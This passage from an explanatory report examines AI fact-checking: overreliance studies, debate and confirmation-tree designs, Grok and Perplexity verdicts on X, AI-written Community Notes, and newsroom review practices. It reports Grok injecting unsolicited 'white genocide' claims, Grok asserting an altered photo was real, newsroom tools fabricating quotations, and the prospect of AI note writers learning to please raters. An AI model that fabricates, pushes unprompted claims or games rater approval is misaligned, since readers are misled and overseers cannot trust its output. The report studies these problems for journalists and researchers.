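The comparison groups differed too. Warren and colleagues' comparison group already saw a verdict, a score and two documents, so adding an explanation changes less than it does in Kim and colleagues' study, where the comparison group saw only an answer. The explanations also differed. Warren and colleagues' quoted the documents and identified the parts that mattered, which may make a mismatch easier to see than a smooth summary does.

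Researchers also count overreliance in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In the data that Berger and colleagues combined, people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 20 percent of the time. That figure covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, while the 36 and 65 percent figures include people who would have made the same mistake without any AI.

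### Putting the evidence on the same screen

Displaying the evidence next to the verdict seems to get people to read it. Warren and colleagues report that people in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, 64 percent of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Convenience is probably part of the reason, but the task was also about fact-checking and involved only two documents per claim.

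The experiment can't show that the evidence reduced overreliance, because everyone had access to it. Kim and colleagues compared Theta's answers with and without links to sources. With the links, people adopted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations increased adoption of right answers more than sources did, but they also increased adoption of wrong ones. If a developer could add only one of the two, sources would be the safer choice.

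Readers might not get the same benefit from a real system. According to Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were accurate and high-quality, so a reader who opened a link next to a wrong answer could find the right one. If a real system found only newspapers that repeated the waiting-list mistake, it would display those, and they would all support its wrong verdict. Readers can use the displayed evidence to notice that a system misread a document, but not that its search missed an important one.

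### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to hide the verdict until the user has judged the claim herself. A user who has already decided that a claim is true will notice if the system labels it false, and has a reason to find out why.

Schmitt and colleagues had everyone rate each item before seeing the system's rating, so their experiment can't show whether rating first helped. Berger and colleagues' data offer some indirect evidence, because in five of the studies they used, the same people judged cases without and with the AI's advice. Across all ten datasets, people mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong (sensitivity d′ = 0.43, response bias c = 0.63).

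Judging first may therefore prevent some overreliance simply by making people stubborn. It also takes time, because an editor has to look at the evidence to form a judgement worth defending, and the tool was supposed to save her some of that work. The technique makes most sense for claims where a published mistake would do serious harm.

### Arguing both sides

A system can also withhold its verdict and present the evidence for and against each possible one. The AI researcher Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". Si and colleagues' paired explanations are a simple version, and their results show when it pays off. Compared with a single explanation, the pair raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. If those effects stayed the same, the pair would give better results overall only for a system with accuracy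 a below the point where

14 × a = 21 × (1 − a)

which is 60 percent. For a more accurate system, showing both sides would still catch more of its errors, but readers would make more mistakes in total. A newsroom might accept that if one false accusation in print costs it more than several delayed stories.

Showing people a fixed argument for each verdict may understate how much opposing arguments can help, because neither side has to answer the other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests a debate in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for opposite verdicts, cite sources and try to rebut each other. People first record their own verdict and confidence, can question either debater, and then decide again. The study finds that debate helps people more than a single GPT-4o "consultant" that argues for whichever verdict the researchers assign it. But a consultant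 that argues for a false verdict when told to is a much worse adviser than a system that is usually right, and Si and colleagues' results suggest that debate would have less of an advantage over such a system.

Developers might want to test such designs on simulated readers, which cost far less than real ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives language models personas and prior beliefs and has them judge debates. As its title indicates, the weaker models, unlike people, didn't correct their judgements, so they are poor substitutes for people in such tests.

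### Keeping human and machine judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose withholding the AI's advice from people. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

If a person is right with probability h and the system with probability m, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

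h × m + h² × (1 − m) + h × (1 − h) × m

The first term covers cases where the first person and the system are both right. The other two cover cases where one of them is wrong and the second person picks the correct verdict. With the accuracies from Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, 0.88 for journalists and 0.75 for the system, the result is 0.66 + 0.19 + 0.08, or 93 percent. The journalists reached 89 percent when they saw the system's ratings. A second journalist would have to judge 31 percent of the items.

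A claim that misleads the software often misleads people too, so real errors aren't independent. Berger and colleagues applied the method to existing judgements from their ten datasets. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong.

The method still did better than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It gained 10.4 points on cases the AI got right and lost 11.9 points on cases the AI got wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. The method is therefore worse at catching the AI's errors than giving people advice that they mostly ignore. Its advantage comes from accepting more of the AI's correct answers.

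The evidence is weaker for news than for the datasets as a whole. The gain was 3 points for political headlines, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 10, and 4.6 points for deepfake videos, with a range from 1 to 8. The headline data come from the 2024 headline experiment, in which ChatGPT was so often unsure that Berger and colleagues put its accuracy at 52 percent. The method needed an average of 1.48 people per headline and 1.42 per video. Berger and colleagues calculated all these results from judgements that people had made separately, so nobody has yet shown how the method would work among colleagues on deadline.

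How much a tiebreaker helps depends on that person's accuracy. In the studies where the same people worked with and without AI, a first judge of middling ability did 9.7 points better with one of the most accurate people as tiebreaker than with AI advice, but 3.3 points worse with one of the least accurate. A newsroom could let junior staff make the first judgement and send only the disagreements to a senior editor.

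If the first person to check a claim and the system make the same mistake, nobody looks again. A newsroom could reduce that risk by letting agreement alone justify publication only for routine claims. It could also research disagreements further instead of settling them by a vote. If the journalists and the system had the accuracies given above and their errors were independent, they would agree on 69 percent of items and be wrong on about 4 percent of those. The real error rate would probably be higher, because people and software often misjudge the same claims.

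## What happens when chatbots give verdicts in public on social media?

On X, a chatbot's verdict appears in public before anyone has checked it. Users who doubt a post tag Grok underneath it, often with the words "@grok is this true?" They can also tag a chatbot from the search company Perplexity. The habit spread after X opened Grok to non-subscribers in December 2024, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

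The Indian news site The Quint describes one such exchange, about a post on schooling in rural India. A user tagged Grok, which endorsed the post, and its author shared a screenshot of the answer in her defence. Someone else asked Perplexity, which also endorsed the post. Then another user reworded the question, and Perplexity's answer changed.

Platforms have meanwhile cut back on human fact-checkers. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and turned to Community Notes, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own Community Notes team, reports that by September 2026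 Meta had ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced its own notes, and TikTok and YouTube had adopted similar systems. Even so, Meta's money still made up about a third of the average fact-checking organisation's revenue in 2025.

### Who asks, and what they ask

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the paper's September 2026 revision lowered the total to 1,555,275.

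People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users may be choosing a chatbot for its perceived politics, as most liberals and conservatives did in He and colleagues' experiment. The choice affects the answer they get, because when both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one called it true and the other false.

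The original version of *@Grok Is This True?* also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the professionals agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. In the revision, which covers 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, close to the professionals' 59.3 percent agreement among themselves. Because the professionals disagreed with one another on about four posts in ten, matching their rate of agreement does not reliably show that Grok's verdicts are right.

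In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, also part of the original version, these verdicts improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

Most requests to Grok are not for fact-checking. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 requests and replies from the first 12 weeks after X integrated Grok into its threads in March 2025, and used a language model to sort them. General questions made up 36.6 percent and requests to verify something 17.8 percent. The share for verification is more than twice the 7.6 percent that Renault and colleagues found, but it covers only those 12 weeks and includes all languages, and the model's labels did not always match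 people's judgements.

Few people see any one answer. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so it probably informed few people besides the person who asked. A Community Note is much more prominent because X attaches it to the post, but it comes later. The median request for verification came six hours after the post, and Grok usually replied within three minutes. For posts that eventually displayed a note, the median delay was 21 hours.

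Only 4.9 percent of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about received any note, and raters approved less than a fifth of those notes. Even among posts that users asked Grok to verify, only 2.2 percent received an approved note. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that more requests to Grok made an approved note more likely. In 2025, the two systems therefore worked largely on different posts.

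### The doubted posts that were true

Wack and Warren compared requests for Grok to verify posts with the Community Notes written about the same posts. They took a random 10 percent of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases like "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. They checked what Community Notes contributors had written about those posts by October 2026. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, which seldom get notes, 29,294 posts remained.

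The researchers used the language model Claude to code each of Grok's answers as true, false, mixed or declined. Claude also coded whether each answer linked to or named a source, referred vaguely to "reports", or gave no source. Two people coded 100 answers as a check. Each agreed with Claude on 74 percent of them, and on at least 96 percent of those that both the person and Claude coded as true or false. Most disagreements were over which answers counted as mixed.

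Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4 percent of them true. When people doubt a post enough to ask about it, the post may therefore be accurate about half the time.

That conclusion depends on Grok's accuracy, though less than one might expect, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose Grok got one in five true posts wrong and one in five false ones. If *t* is the real share of true posts, then

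0.8 × *t* + 0.2 × (1 − *t*) = 0.514

and *t* is 52 percent. Only a lopsided error rate would change the picture much. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge a sample of 600 requests. It agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, although two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistakes. Grok's poor results on images in the Maldita.es audit matter little to this total, because only 5 percent of the requests were about whether an image or video was authentic.

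The answers were poorly sourced. Only 30.4 percent linked to or named a source, 59.8 percent mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave a verdict with no support. Users who received a correct verdict of "true" usually could not confirm it without searching themselves.

Community Notes offered even less help to people who doubted accurate posts. Of the posts Grok judged true, 89.6 percent received no note, and 1.6 percent displayed a note calling them misleading. Some of those notes may have been justified, because more than a third addressed framing, missing context or side details rather than the main claim, and a post could be both true and misleading.

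Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them because its software gives "helpful" status only to notes that call a post misleading. X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It has since let raters reject confirming notes again but not approve them for display, although it says it plans to allow that. The raters' objection may no longer hold, since 60.6 percent of ratings of confirming notes on the sampled posts were "helpful", compared with 50 percent for notes calling a post misleading.

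Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8 percent of verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". At one of them, Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, the share was 73.7 percent. The low overall share therefore probably reflects which claims fact-checkers choose more than any difficulty in confirming true ones. To a reader, a missing note could mean that contributors found the post accurate, that raters couldn't agree, or that nobody checked it. Pennycook and colleagues' experiment with "TRUE" labels suggests that displaying confirmations would help.

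### How software writes a Community Note

Community Notes doesn't count votes. A program estimates how helpful a note would seem to people regardless of their politics, using the model

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *w*

where *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater tends to be, and *h* is the note's general helpfulness. The program learns the rater's viewpoint *v* and the note's slant *w* from patterns of past agreement. In practice, *v* runs from left (negative) to right (positive). A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X displays a note if *h* is high enough.

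Suppose 90 raters on the left (*v* = −1) find a note helpful and ten on the right (*v* = 1) find it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the model attributes the split to politics and predicts a rating of only 0.5 from someone in the middle. If 70 percent of each side find a second note helpful, its average and its predicted rating from someone in the middle are both 0.7. If *m* is 0.3 and raters are of average generosity, *h* is 0.2 for the first note and 0.4 for the second, so the second note scores higher despite its lower average. The real program also pulls *h* towards zero when a note has few ratings, and in effect a note needs at least ten before X displays it.

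X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. A developer's program must first submit 50 test notes, and software checks whether the links work, whether the language is abusive and whether the notes address the post without adding opinion. The program can then choose posts from lists that X compiles using users' requests for notes and replies such as "@grok is this true?", so a question to Grok can now lead to a note. Writers whose notes do well with raters may submit more, up to 500 a day. Raters can see that a note is AI-generated, and they alone decide whether it appears.

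AI accounts soon wrote a large share of the notes that readers see. In November 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In June, a single AI writer, the Community Writer, wrote 52 percent. SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, built it on versions of Grok. Versions of Grok therefore answer questions under posts and also write about half of the visible notes.

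Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42 percent had only AI-written proposals and 30 percent had only human ones. The total number of displayed notes also rose 86 percent in about a year. But some people may have stopped writing notes because an AI draft was already there, and these figures can't show how often that happened.

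### Testing an AI writer on real raters

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence about posts that users had flagged. GPT-5 mini then decided whether each post needed a note. It dropped 29 percent of posts as unlikely to mislead and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and software checked each note's links, length and tone before submitting it.

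The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets of notes 108,169 ratings. The raters had not signed up for an experiment, so the results are more realistic than those of most studies of AI fact-checking.

X displayed 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human ones, but the AI's later start may explain some of the gap. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring program penalises notes with few ratings.

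Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage varied with the rater's viewpoint *v*:

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × *v* − 0.190 × *v*²

The formula gives AI notes an advantage of 0.10 for a rater at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.01 for a rater at +0.5, on the right. Beyond about +0.55, human notes have the advantage. Right-leaning raters preferred the AI notes on average, but the most conservative among them probably didn't.

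In another comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the notes' scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. There was no clear difference in how many notes would have qualified for display. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were identical 71 percent of the time. The AI notes were at least competitive with the volunteers' notes, but few raters found them much better.

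R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much larger gap over seven months, with X displaying 18 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. But it compares all notes on all posts, and people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees or rates, so Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts is better evidence of quality.

Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2 versus 51.2 percent) and called them biased less often. But among ratings that weren't fully favourable, 36.6 percent said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. The AI often took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them. Raters ticked "incorrect" about equally often for both, so these results don't suggest that the AI notes were more accurate.

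X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it after contributors rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated the collaborative ones.

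### What agreement between opponents can catch

Raters with different politics must approve a rated note before most readers see it, but a chatbot's reply needs no such approval. In May 2025, Grok began making unsolicited claims about "white genocide", as DW reported, and they went straight into public threads.

There is good evidence that the notes that pass are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But the study dates from 2024, before AI systems wrote notes, and plenty of authoritative sources cover vaccines.

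Raters with opposing politics can catch slanted wording or one-sided evidence, since at least one side has a motive to object, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that both sides share. If newspapers of the left and right had all made the waiting-list mistake, a note repeating it would look well sourced to everyone. Raters' politics also don't help them recognise convincing fakes, such as altered images. Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for their AI's notes on posts about AI-generated content, and they suggest adding tools such as reverse image search.

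X also withholds an accurate note if only one side accepts it, however many people on that side approve. This rule keeps partisan groups from promoting their own notes, but it has the greatest effect on the political claims that fact-checkers care about most. According to the R Street Institute, X displayed only 5.7 percent of the notes on politics written by humans and 15.8 percent of those written by AI.

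AI writers may also learn to please raters. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people had found helpful, and another program deletes notes that are doing badly with raters. These practices favor clear writing and good links, but they also favor any error that raters tend to miss. Nobody has yet shown that they have made the notes less accurate. Finding out would require an independent check of a sample, because the ratings don't reflect mistakes that raters overlooked.

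Notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never display one. AI drafts save writing time, but people still have to rate them.

### Two wrong verdicts and where they went

On September 24, 2026, Donald Trump hosted a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. By the next morning, a picture that appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at the dinner was attracting a lot of attention online. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, traced it to a genuine photograph by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images that someone had altered with AI. In the original, Musk is not balancing cutlery.

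Novak asked Grok whether the picture was real. Grok said yes and described the dinner. Novak asked what Musk was doing, then why Musk was holding his cutlery that way, and Grok explained it as a casual gesture. When Novak asked again whether the picture was real, Grok said it was sure, with "no indication it's AI-generated or manipulated". The error made Musk, who owns Grok, look foolish, so deliberate bias is an unlikely explanation.

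Grok repeated its mistake over four questions, arguing that the people, clothing and room all matched the documented event. They did, because most of the picture was genuine. Checking those details could not reveal that one man's hands had been changed, but comparing the picture with Getty's original, which was widely available online, would have revealed it immediately. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both identified the picture as fake, and Gemini pointed to the warped cutlery. Microsoft's Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

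The picture had no Community Note when Novak published his article early in the afternoon after the dinner. The raters had yet to correct anything, though they hadn't approved anything false. A second fake from the dinner had already fooled Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who called it "Photo of the year" and later deleted his post.

Novak asked Grok the questions himself, so his article documents a repeated error but not how widely it spread. The median reply got 44 views, so a wrong verdict is more likely to spread because many people ask the same question than because many read the same answer. The answers may also conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts.

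An AI-written verdict can spread even if it is never approved, because a screenshot of a draft can pass for an approved correction. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the top contributors to Community Notes on X, drafted a note wrongly claiming that the television channel MSNBC had presented footage from 2017 as a "No Kings" protest. Raters never approved the note, so X never displayed it to ordinary readers. But contributors can see drafts, and a screenshot of this one spread until it reached a post by a United States senator, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

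Grok also told users that the footage dated from 2017, but reverse image searches found no copy of the video from before October 2025. Grok corrected itself two days later, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. The site suspects that Grok had relied on Community Notes, although both programs could have made the same mistake separately. Grok's answer would have looked like independent confirmation to a user who had already seen the screenshot.

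## How do newsrooms check a machine's verdict before publishing?

A newsroom can catch a wrong verdict before the public sees it, which nobody can do with a Grok reply on X. Whether it does depends on who reviews the verdict and how much time they have.

### What fact-checkers allow and forbid

A study presented at a German conference in June 2026 compared what fact-checkers said in interviews with the written AI guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports that the two largely agreed. The interviewees treated AI as a supporting tool and wanted a person to be responsible for all content. The guidelines also require human oversight and openness about AI use, and often forbid producing content automatically.

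This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most fact-checking organisations are small, so some interviewees may have helped write the rules. Their descriptions of their work may also differ from what they do when they are busy.

In the International Fact-Checking Network's February 2026 survey, 30.7 percent of organisations used AI for writing or editing and 37.2 percent for producing images, video or audio. These uses can comply with a ban on automated production if a person directs the work and approves the result.

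| Fact-checking organisations that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use no AI | 20% | 5.1% |
| Have formal guidelines on AI | 32% | 50.4% |
| Expect AI to take the lead in their work within three years | 12.9% | 5.8% |

Another 27 percent were still writing their guidelines. Asked whether they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 40 percent said yes, 4.6 percent said no and 51.5 percent said the question didn't apply to them. Each organisation decides for itself what counts as significant, and since 77.4 percent use AI for research, many in the last group must use it in ways they don't consider significant.

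The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, found that newsroom policies on AI tend to favour principles and values over practical guidance. For example, an editor who reads that a person must check everything still doesn't know whether to open every link or only the important ones.

### Where a person steps in

At Full Fact, software suggests claims, and people then decide whether to investigate each one and what the verdict is.

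NewsGuard AI, a chatbot from the company that rates news sites, relies on work that journalists do in advance, and readers get its answers directly. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's journalists have rated as generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 they have evaluated. It also uses 41 editorial safeguards and a database of claims the company has already debunked.

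Using vetted sources plausibly reduces the risk of spreading misinformation, as the company argues, but a generally reliable newspaper can still confuse hospital cases with patients, and the chatbot can misread an accurate article. The vetted sources also include government websites and research universities.

Some fact-checkers run their own public chatbots. *Mapeando los usos y percepciones de la IA*, a study of Mediterranean Europe, found that seven organisations, or 36.8 percent, had developed their own tools. Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations working across 41 countries, and found uses ranging from simple conversations with a chatbot to systems built in-house. The interviewees described language models as assistants in work led by people. A public chatbot does not fit that description well, because readers see its answers before any fact-checker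 does.

Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Røros, Norway, built a tool for its own staff. Vold (2026) describes in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* how the paper has used AI on hundreds of stories since January. When its editors asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the model repeatedly produced quotations, although the minutes contained none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. Models also mixed up dates and sums, and stated conclusions with more certainty than the sources justified.

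Having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced quotation errors. For written sources, a simple text search could catch more of them by checking whether each direct quotation appears in the document. Fjell-Ljom's editors prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are sufficient. They leave the final decision to a person whenever a task requires journalistic judgement or an error would have serious consequences.

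Speakers at a 2026 conference described made-up quotations in summaries from newsrooms' own tools, according to Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026*. Two speakers recommended checking quotations against the original document and calling sources back.

### Caulfield's overnight batch

Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, would have people validate his agent's output at the end, a step he says is still required. After the agent checked 82 photographs from X overnight, he predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising a largely batched, AI-driven process, and he expects the profession to thrive.

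His best example is a post claiming that a picture of two children buying the video game San Andreas showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez in 2004. The agent found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops on June 7, 2005. Anyone can confirm this evidence by opening the announcement and looking at the picture, though few people would have thought to look for the release date.

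There is a strong case for supervising checks like this, because the evidence is hard to find but easy to confirm. In another check, the agent traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 newspaper photograph in which he wore something else. A reviewer only has to compare the two pictures to confirm the finding.

A third check would take longer to confirm. A post showed a picture of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened and said the brace had caused his death. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a type of AI watermark, so Caulfield checked for it himself in about 30 seconds. He found that someone had used AI on the picture, but the test didn't show which part. The agent also cited a medical review that describes the brace's role in Kennedy's death as disputed. To confirm that, someone would have to read the relevant part of the review and decide whether "disputed"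 is a fair summary.

Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees reported invented facts, hard-to-trace sources and uneven performance across languages when using AI tools. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), also based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, reports that they saw AI writers of Community Notes as able to support other work but not replace it. The fact-checkers in the study that Fengler describes considered AI-detection tools unreliable and found it hard to explain to readers what "60–70% AI-generated" means.

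These interviews and the February survey came before Caulfield's test, so they are weak evidence about what the newest agents can do. But newsrooms still need to trace the sources of a more capable agent. Caulfield and the sceptics agree that a person should make the final judgment. They disagree about how much of the research that person can leave to a machine and still vouch for the result.

### What it costs to review a batch

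Caulfield went through all 82 checks but doesn't say how long it took, so any estimate of the time rests on assumptions. The three checks he shows in detail contain six, four and eight links, an average of six. If the rest are similar, the 82 checks contain about 492 links.

The times per link in this table are invented for illustration. The last column is for a reviewer who opens only the two links that matter most to each verdict.

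| Minutes per link | Hours to check all 492 links | Photographs one person can review in seven hours | Hours to check two links per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 70 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 35 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 41 | 14 | 13.7 |

Even the slowest review could save a lot of work. If a person needed two hours to check each photograph from scratch, the batch would take 164 hours, four times the 41 hours for the slowest review in the table. But the agent can produce another batch every night. At two minutes per link, one reviewer would finish 35 photographs a day and leave 47 for later, so the reviewers, rather than the agent, would limit the newsroom's output.

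At two minutes per link, the review would fit within a single day if the newsroom opened only two links per photograph. For the San Andreas picture, the obvious choices are the image and the publisher's announcement. But the newsroom may then publish sentences that depend on links nobody opened. If each link had a 94 percent chance of supporting its sentence, the highest rate in the citation tests described earlier, about 30 of the 492 links would not support theirs. If these failures were independent, 31 percent of checks with six links would contain at least one (1 − 0.94⁶). Those tests involved written research reports, so the rate for photographs could be quite different.

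Searching for evidence the agent had missed, at ten minutes per photograph, would add 13.7 hours to a reviewer's work on the batch. A newsroom might reserve this extra search for verdicts that accuse someone of lying or could cause harm if wrong.

### Why some checks take only seconds

Review can be much faster when the reviewer already knows the answer. Trattner, who directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what resources human review takes, and he describes their answers in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026).

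At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, AI may not write the newspaper's own stories, but it writes a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks it, then an editor. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. With up to 20 stories a day, that would save reporters about 20 to 100 minutes.

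The editor's check takes a minute or two. It adds no time if the editor would have read a human-written version anyway. Otherwise, the slowest checks could take slightly longer than it would have taken a person to write the text.

About one in ten of the short versions needs a correction, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. The development editor says invented facts almost never occur, but a colleague at Schibsted Media, which owns the paper, told Trattner that invented facts are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner suggests both may be right, because summarising one finished story is a narrow task and the story's reporter can quickly spot mistakes.

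None of the three organisations had measured the time. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende also help fund Trattner's centre, and he is preparing a funding application with Fjell-Ljom, the third. The estimates are still useful because they identify a condition for quick review, which is that the person checking the text did the original work.

When an agent reaches a verdict overnight, nobody in the newsroom has done the original work, so the reviewer is in a similar position to the office workers in two surveys that Trattner cites. In one, correcting or redoing AI's work took up nearly 40 percent of the time it had saved employees. In the other, employees took nearly two hours to deal with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates and concern documents longer than a news summary, though many fact-checks are also longer than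 that.

A newsroom can recover some of the advantage by choosing reviewers who know the subject. A health reporter who knows how hospitals count cases could review the waiting-list verdict almost as quickly as Bergens Tidende's reporters review their summaries, while a general editor would have to learn that first.

Software can also screen the output before a person sees it. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms editors do too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. That rate doesn't show how accurate the second model is, because it may have rejected good suggestions and passed bad ones.

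### Testing a tool before and after buying it

*Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, an October 2026 CNTI review (Dungee, 2026), finds that researchers have done many studies of how news organisations use AI but have paid little attention to how they evaluate it. Newsrooms therefore have little research to guide their choice of tools. No single set of criteria fits every use, so a newsroom first has to decide what problem it wants to solve, what output it needs and how staff will use that output. It can then choose what to measure, such as precision or recall.

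Trying a tool informally is easier than running structured tests, but the resulting impression can mislead. Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI tools, told the Columbia Journalism Review that informal comparisons mostly measure which chatbot's style people prefer. The magazine's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* describes more structured tests of two kinds of tool, which its author worked on with academics and other journalists.

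Trattner has argued in the Norwegian trade press that editors should be able to test a tool on their own stories before signing a contract. He also warns that a good average can hide failures in the few cases where mistakes do the most harm. A small test can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a tool drops an important qualification from one court document in 50. A newsroom that tried it on 30 documents would have a 55 percent chance of seeing no such error (0.98³⁰). It would need to test 149 documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

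A successful test can also go out of date. Patron (2026), in *KI i redaksjonen*, calls a test at purchase a snapshot because the supplier may later update the model. He imagines a local paper whose tool passed its tests but, three months later, writes that a man "was convicted" without mentioning that the judgment is under appeal. The paper's staff should correct the story, check other stories for the same mistake and add the document to the test set so they can test the next version on it.

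Fjell-Ljom runs models from the French company Mistral on its own computer, so they change only when the staff replace them. This also keeps confidential documents in the building, but local models aren't always as capable as commercial services. Vold says the paper has tested its tools on many tasks but hasn't yet built a set of tests it can repeat whenever something changes.

### Who answers for a published error

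A newsroom is responsible to its readers for what it publishes, whoever supplied the software. Responsibility within the newsroom is harder to track because one person may choose the tool, another run it and a third approve the article. Patron recommends a register with one line for each use of AI, naming the task, the person responsible, the material the tool may access and the human check required before publication. He suggests listing uses instead of products because the same language model may be harmless for suggesting headlines but risky for summarising a judgment.

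The legal consequences of a false accusation depend on national law. The share of fact-checking organisations facing lawsuits rose from 16.4 percent in 2024 to 20.4 percent in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network, though its survey doesn't link these lawsuits to AI. An editor who expects to defend a verdict in court still has good reason to read its sources before publishing it.

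### What the EU AI Act requires

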